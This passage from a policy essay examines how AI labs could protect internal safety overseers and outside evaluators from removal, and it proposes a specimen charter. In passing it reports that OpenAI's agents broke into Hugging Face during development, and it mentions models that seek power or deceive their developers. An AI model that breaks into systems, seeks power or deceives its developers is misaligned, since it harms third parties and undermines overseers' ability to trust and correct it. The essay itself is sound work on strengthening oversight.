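Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management's control. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, eventually including a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first ones, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Executives cannot dismiss them, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, so investors could weaken it.

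The trust does not approve individual models. If the trustees thought a launch was too dangerous, they could pressure the directors and eventually replace them, but replacing directors is slow, and it is a drastic step if the trustees only want to delay the launch by a month.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds day-to-day authority, approves relevant deployment decisions along with the chief executive, and must tell the board about serious breaches of the company's safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and senior executive, took the post in 2024. A founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but he has far more money at stake in the company's success and is partly reviewing the work of a leadership team he belongs to. The policy does not specify the grounds on which Anthropic may remove the officer.

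Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and can take complaints about the officer to the board. The company promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Unlike SB 53, these promises cover any employee, but Anthropic can still remove people at will and can rewrite its policy.

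### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs have published less about who their overseers are. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both led by senior people at the lab. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs approval from an internal governance body before release. The framework does not specify who appoints that body's members or how they can be removed.

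Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* leaves the decision to senior leaders, after a review by staff from several disciplines. A board committee would not be much safer from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because he controls most shareholder votes and can replace directors. xAI's 2025 risk management framework describes making named staff responsible for particular risks and letting employees raise concerns about imminent threats with government agencies. It does not protect the named staff from removal, and Elon Musk controls the company.

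At these five labs, the only overseers known to be safe from removal by the executives they oversee are Anthropic's trustees and, as long as the rest of the board supports them, the members of OpenAI's committee. Both groups rely on information from employees who have no such protection.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who removes, and for what reasons | Can delay a release | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
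| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Presumably the same board; reasons undisclosed | Yes | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's internal advisory group | Chief executive or designee | Undisclosed; terms last a year | No, it only recommends | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Undisclosed; terms last a year, and shareholders can change the trust | Only through the directors it elects | Undisclosed |
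| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes, by withholding approval | Undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | An internal body can, for the most capable models | Undisclosed |
| Meta's senior reviewers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes, but they are executives | Undisclosed |
| xAI's risk owners | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

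## Which protections would make an internal safety function trustworthy

A lab could borrow most of the wording it needs to protect its safety lead from existing rules. European law limits when companies may dismiss their data protection officers and when banks may remove their heads of risk, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives the director of its evaluation office a single term. But organisations have found ways around most kinds of protection. Trump ignored the rule requiring notice before inspectors general are removed in 2025, and Erdoğan deleted the Turkish central bank governor's term by decree. Managers can also appoint an ally, cut the overseer's staff or dissolve the team.

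| Protection | Threat it meets | How a lab could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only by independent directors | A chief executive dismisses the author of a warning | Replace the directors, or persuade them every time |
| Consent of an outside body | Directors side with management | Act without consent and fight a lawsuit later |
| Listed causes | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Allege misconduct |
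| Notice with reasons | Sudden, unexplained removal | Give vague reasons, or none |
| Single non-renewable term | Softer reports to win reappointment | Shorten the term, or appoint an ally at the next vacancy |
| Guaranteed budget | Managers starve the team of money or computing power | Give the team more work for the same budget |
| Control over staff | Managers transfer or dismiss the testers | Freeze hiring across the company |
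| Pay and shares that survive dismissal | Fear of financial loss | Allege misconduct that forfeits them |
| Access to models and records | Managers withhold information | Keep sensitive discussions out of the records |
| Right to report to the board or publish | Managers edit or bury a report | Claim that the contents are secret |

A chief executive has more reason to appoint an ally as safety lead when the lead is hard to remove, so the directors who can remove the lead should also make the appointment.

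### Rules against dismissal

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires many companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale to have a data protection officer, who checks whether the company obeys the law. Under Article 38(3), the officer "shall not be dismissed or penalised" by the company "for performing his [or her] tasks". The article also bars the company from telling the officer how to do the work, and requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management.

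This rule depends on the company's motive. A company that dismisses an officer after a critical report can give another reason, as labs have in most of their disputed dismissals, and a court then has to decide whether to believe it. Germany avoids much of this difficulty with a stricter rule. German companies that are required to have an officer may dismiss that person only for "just cause", meaning facts serious enough to end the contract without notice. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post, so a company cannot move the officer to another job and fire them a month later.

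The German rule has protected an officer whose company said it was reorganising. The German company Leistritz made its head of legal affairs its data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice, saying that it was restructuring and would outsource both her legal and her data protection work. German courts held the dismissal invalid because restructuring was not just cause, and they did not have to decide whether the company had wanted to punish her. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the European Court of Justice allowed Germany to keep the rule, as long as companies could still dismiss an officer who no longer had the professional skills for the job or did not do it properly. The court later applied the same reasoning to removing an officer from the post itself, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*.

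A lab could not get the same result by copying the German wording into a contract. The law required Leistritz to have a data protection officer, so the company could outsource the work but not abolish it. A lab bound only by the contract could dissolve its catastrophic-risk team and keep the safety lead employed with no work to do. A useful rule would have to protect the team's work as well as the person in charge of it.

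Employers can also get around the German rule. Niemann and Wypych, in *BAG follows ECJ ruling*, explain that Germany's Federal Labour Court did not completely rule out restructuring as a just cause. It might count if a company would otherwise have to pay a former officer for years with no work to do. They add that a company wanting flexibility is safest appointing an officer temporarily or hiring one from outside. A lab could similarly leave an acting head in a protected post for years, so its rules should limit how long anyone can serve as acting head.

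Bank rules restrict who can remove an overseer. Under *Prudential Supervision*, a part of the EU's banking directive, a bank may remove its head of risk only if the directors who oversee its executives agree beforehand. The chief executive therefore cannot act alone, though the directors can approve a removal for any reason. The head of risk must also be able to go to those directors directly.

Irish rules also let a smaller, simpler bank give the chief risk officer's work to someone who already holds another control post, but only if the central bank approves first, according to the text published by Better Regulation. Requiring a lab to get a regulator's consent before dividing up its safety team would be a similar check, but consent could be slow, and the regulator might know too little about the lab to judge the plan. A narrower power to postpone the change until the directors had read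 the team's pending reports would prevent the most suspicious reorganisations, those shortly before a launch.

### A single term

The IMF lends to governments, and its Independent Evaluation Office evaluates its work. Under the office's *Terms of Reference*, the IMF's Executive Board appoints the director for one six-year term, which it can extend by at most a year in exceptional circumstances. The director cannot join the IMF's regular staff afterwards. These rules leave the director with no reappointment or later staff job to protect.

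The director can still lose the job at any time if the Executive Board agrees, but the managers whose work the director evaluates have no power to dismiss the director. The auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position under the new rules, because they could still lose work but no longer depended on the plants.

The IMF treats its head of internal investigations differently. The managing director, who runs the organisation, appoints this person for three years after consulting staff representatives, and the appointment can be renewed once, for six more years. An investigator in the third year therefore has a reason to care what the managing director thinks. Comparing the two offices' reports might show whether this affects what the investigator reports, although the offices do different work.

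Some evidence from other fields supports limiting overseers to a single term. Central banks whose governors could be reappointed were especially likely to report a small profit instead of a small loss, and judges in Washington State who were about to retire did not become harsher before an election. Neither finding comes from an experiment or concerns safety reports.

A six-year term may be too long for a safety lead at an AI lab. In 2025 Gomez and colleagues estimated that major model releases come roughly 110 days apart. At that rate, a safety lead would review about 20 releases in six years, or about ten in three. A shorter term limits the damage a poor appointment can do, but leaves less time to learn the job.

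The IMF's managing director has argued that the evaluation office should keep its distance from the Board too. The Board approves all IMF lending (*Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation*), so it has its own decisions to defend. Directors who approve model launches would have the same conflict. If they approved a dangerous model, an overseer whom only they could remove would have to report their mistake to them. A right to publish or to report to a regulator would help in that case.

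The evaluation office is an imperfect model for a lab's safety lead because it mostly reviews past decisions, while a safety lead is most useful before a launch. The office's terms require it to avoid interfering with current programmes, so its independence rarely delays anything.

### Budget, staff, pay and access

A manager who cannot remove an overseer may still be able to make the job impossible. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) try to prevent this by having a company's board "authorize the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive", approve the audit team's budget and plans, and meet that executive without managers present. The board should also work with managers to give the team unrestricted access to records and staff.

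Under the standards, a company can drop any of these "essential conditions" if the board, senior managers and the chief audit executive agree that it is unnecessary, and the chief audit executive records the reasons and what will replace it. A chief audit executive who is worried about keeping the job may well agree. One who refuses can record the disagreement and show it to the outside assessor who reviews the team's work. The standards also give the board only an advisory role in setting the chief audit executive's pay. In Prendergast's model, workers lean towards the opinions of whoever judges their performance, so a lab's directors should probably set the safety lead's pay themselves.

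A budget guarantee for a lab's safety team has to cover computing power as well as money. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power over four years, so the company could fall far behind without clearly breaking the promise. A quarterly minimum, with the amount actually provided reported to the directors, would have exposed the shortfall within months.

The director of the IMF's evaluation office hires and dismisses its staff, most of whom must come from outside the IMF. Those who come from inside and serve up to six years can return to their old job or an equivalent one, unless the office dismisses them for misconduct or unsatisfactory performance. A lab could offer its researchers the same right, so that they could spend a few years in oversight without losing their careers. But someone who plans to go back to a research team has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The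 IMF makes managers who join the office from outside wait a year before they can take a regular staff job.

Letting overseers keep compensation after dismissal directly reduces their fear of speaking up. In the earlier example of the overseer's rule, letting the safety lead keep the unvested shares would cut the expected cost of speaking up from $150,000 to $30,000, so the lead would give the warning.

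Misconduct is a harder case. Letting the lead keep the shares whatever happens weakens the lab's deterrent against leaks, but if misconduct forfeits them, the lab saves money by alleging it. A neutral trustee could hold the shares until someone independent had examined the allegation. Paying overseers entirely in cash would avoid the problem and stop them from losing money when a warning lowered the company's value. However, it might put off good candidates while a lab's share price was rising.

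The director of the IMF's evaluation office has a right to information from managers and staff, except where lawyer–client privilege applies. The office alone drafts its reports. There is a strong presumption that it will publish them promptly with management's comments, though the Board can block publication in exceptional circumstances. A lab would need to keep more information secret than the IMF does, but it could adopt the same presumption, so that anyone who wanted to withhold a report had to justify doing so.

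### Internal audit for labs

Schuett argued that labs should adopt internal audit because other industries already know how to run it. A head of risk would tell the board how dangerous a model is, and a head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that assessment. Internal auditors could look for dangers that nobody had tested for, and sit in on discussions of test results to challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether the lab follows its own safety framework. Schuett thought this check was especially needed where the framework requires the lab to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find them adequate.

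Schuett also proposed making internal audit a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors without taking secrets outside the company, and the auditors could take the case to the board. This works only if the auditors are hard to intimidate, and Schuett warned that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them.

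Gomez and colleagues later compared employing the auditors, hiring an outside firm, and combining the two. Employees know the company and can see secrets safely, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs broad access to sensitive material and may hope to sell the lab other services. Gomez and colleagues thought combining the two offered the best balance, though it makes responsibilities harder to keep clear.

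Gomez and colleagues also pointed out that cheaper audits miss more. Auditors can rely mainly on interviews and documents to check who approves launches, and their findings stay valid for a long time because such arrangements seldom change. But the credit agency Equifax had documented policies on security incidents and still failed to fix known flaws before its 2017 data breach. Checking the models themselves is much more informative, but it needs scarce specialists and the results go out of date quickly. Annual audits, the usual standard for high-risk areas, would miss several releases, so the researchers suggested adding rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks.

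Labs need to improve their risk oversight considerably. Among the twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a right to warn, audit or publish is not enough, because somebody must be able to stop a system in time. It compares this person to a worker on a Toyota assembly line, who can pull a cord to halt production without fear of punishment. The paper also proposes that labs record who objected before each important decision and publish how many decisions changed as a result. An outside supervisor would keep the objectors' names so that junior staff could object safely.

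Protecting an overseer's tenure is riskier if the overseer can stop launches, because a mistaken overseer could then cause long delays that nobody could correct. Maskin and Tirole's model suggests that officials who are hard to remove should have less discretion. A lab could therefore let a protected safety lead hold a launch only until the directors had read the warning and answered it in writing. The directors would remain responsible for the decision and could not later say they hadn't known about the danger.

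### Mistaken overseers, leaks and missing information

Tenure protection also protects incompetent overseers. The permitted causes for removal should therefore include persistent incompetence, as the Leistritz ruling requires for data protection officers. But this is also the easiest cause to abuse, since an executive can cite any mistaken warning as evidence of incompetence. The directors would have better evidence if outsiders reran a random fifth of the lead's tests. If the outsiders kept finding dangers that the lead had missed, the directors could remove the lead without relying on the opinion of anyone who wanted the launch.

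Leaks are a harder problem because a lab may need to respond within hours. ABC News reported that OpenAI described the conduct of the three researchers it fired in October as a "breach of trust". No company can leave someone with full access to its secrets while it investigates a serious leak, but it can suspend their access without firing them. The lab could do this immediately, keep paying the overseer, and give the directors 30 days to examine the evidence. The overseer's deputy would finish any pending report so that managers couldn't use a suspension to avoid scrutiny of a launch.

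Clear rules on outside contacts, which Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to provide, would also prevent some disputes. Job protection can go together with a duty of secrecy, and the GDPR gives data protection officers both. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit what a leak could reveal, such as letting auditors examine the most sensitive material only in a secure "clean room".

Managers may tell a protected overseer less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Direct access to test logs makes the overseer less dependent on managers, and requiring every report to list refused requests makes open obstruction embarrassing. Neither measure lets the overseer hear what engineers say over lunch. A lab could place its junior testers among the engineers, where they would hear such remarks, and give a secure position to the person who collects the testers' findings and reports to the directors.

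Finding qualified people may be the hardest problem. Schuett saw few candidates who understood both AI and internal audit, and recommended training people from both fields. A secure job might attract some candidates, but a ban on working for the lab afterwards would put others off, especially if only a handful of companies can use their skills.

### Outside evaluators

A lab could instead leave its own staff removable and rely on outsiders whom it cannot dismiss. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. EconoTimes'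 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Six people from Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will work inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain the work's conditions and limits publicly. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but nobody outside OpenAI could hold the company to that promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

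Evaluators who work inside a lab can find problems that they would miss by testing a finished model. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, so a test just before release could not have prevented the attack. The danger may also lie in a company's monitoring as well as in the model.

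Outside evaluators' positions are also insecure. A lab cannot fire METR's staff, but it can decline to renew its agreement with METR. A team with four months of access needs a renewal almost as soon as it has learned how the lab works. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

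More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks labs to leave editorial control with evaluators and never make payment depend on findings. It also asks each lab to admit several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Several evaluators are less likely than one to miss a danger, but a lab could renew the contracts of the mildest and drop the harshest, much as companies look for lenient auditors. Publishing the evaluators' disagreements would at least let readers see which evaluator the lab had dropped.

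Longer agreements would help, as would requiring a lab to publish its reasons for ending one early. The Gujarat experiment suggests going further by having labs pay into a common fund and an independent body assign the evaluators. That body would have to avoid assigning people who had recently worked for a competitor, which is difficult in a small field.

Outside overseers still depend on insiders, because they may not know which logs to ask for, and an employee who tells them could be fired. Inside overseers know where to look but risk more by reporting what they find. The two have different weaknesses, so a lab has good reason to use both.

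### Which posts to protect

Protection matters most for the few people who many findings must pass through. At a typical lab, these might be the head of dangerous-capability testing, the person who signs the system card, and the head of internal audit if there is one. In surveys of internal auditors, heads of department more often reported being ordered to change findings than a broader group of auditors did, which also suggests protecting heads of department first.

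Protecting every safety researcher would cost much more than protecting only senior overseers. Suppose a lab promised $1.5 million to each protected person it removed without cause, and removed one in 20 of them each year. Protecting 200 researchers would cost $15 million a year, while protecting eight senior overseers would cost $600,000. A large lab could afford either. The bigger drawback of protecting every researcher would be that managers couldn't move people between projects as easily when research priorities changed, which they often do quickly.

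But a secure head is not enough if junior testers are afraid to tell that person what they find. The head should therefore control their hiring and dismissal, as the IMF's evaluation director does. A head who dislikes bad news could then silence the whole team, much as the new inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs cut sections from a report. Junior testers therefore need their own right to send the directors a written disagreement without being punished for it.

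### A specimen charter

A lab's charter for its safety lead might read:

> (1) The independent directors, none of whom may hold significant shares in the company, appoint the Safety Lead, set the Lead's pay and alone may remove the Lead. (2) The Lead serves one four-year term and may not join a team whose models the Lead reviewed during the term or for a year afterwards. (3) The directors may remove the Lead early only for serious misconduct, incapacity or persistent incompetence, and must first give the Lead the evidence and 30 days to answer it. Hiding a finding is misconduct. (4) The directors may suspend the Lead's access to secrets during those 30 days, but pay and vesting continue, and the Lead's deputy completes any pending report. A Lead removed without proven misconduct keeps all shares. (5) The Lead hires and dismisses the safety staff. The company may not cut their budget or computing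 power, or merge, dissolve or reassign their work, without the directors' approval and a published explanation. (6) The Lead has direct access to all models, test logs and incident records, and lists any refusal of access in the next report. (7) The Lead reports to the directors before every major launch, and no manager may edit the report. Safety staff may attach disagreements. The launch may not proceed until the directors answer the report in writing. (8) The company publishes a summary of the report within 60 days, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. (9) An outside evaluator chosen by the directors repeats a random fifth of the tests and may say publicly whether the summary omits anything important. (10) No change to this charter affects a serving Lead without the consent of an outside trustee.

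The clauses have very different support:

| Clause | Main support | Evidence or argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent directors | Such directors, especially those with little stock, protected auditors better after a warning | Evidence from comparisons of companies |
| 2. Single term | Central bank accounts and judges' sentences | Evidence from officials in other fields |
| 3. Listed causes and a hearing | Lisa Cook and the Leistritz officer | Evidence that it can block or delay removal; argument that it increases candor |
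| 4. Suspension with pay | The overseer's rule | Argument |
| 5. Staff, budget and reorganisation | Cuts at inspector general offices; OpenAI's closed teams | Evidence of the threat; argument for the remedy |
| 6. Access | Agencies that refused inspectors general records | Evidence of the threat; argument for the remedy |
| 7. Unedited reports and a short hold | Edited reports at Veterans Affairs | Evidence of the threat; argument for the remedy |
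| 8. Publication | The IMF's practice | Argument |
| 9. Repeat tests | The Gujarat experiment | Evidence from a randomised experiment that changed several rules at once |
| 10. Limits on changes | Turkey's decree | Evidence of the threat; argument for the remedy |

A charter also needs someone who can enforce it. If it is only a company policy, the directors can ignore it and the lead may have no claim in court. Writing its terms into the lead's employment contract would let the lead sue, and a contract with the outside trustee would let the trustee sue even if the lead accepted a settlement and left. A large lab could also include the charter in the safety framework that California requires it to publish. The lab would then have to publicly justify any material change, and the state could fine it for breaking the charter. The fine would be small for such a company, but an investigation by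 the attorney general would be harder to ignore.
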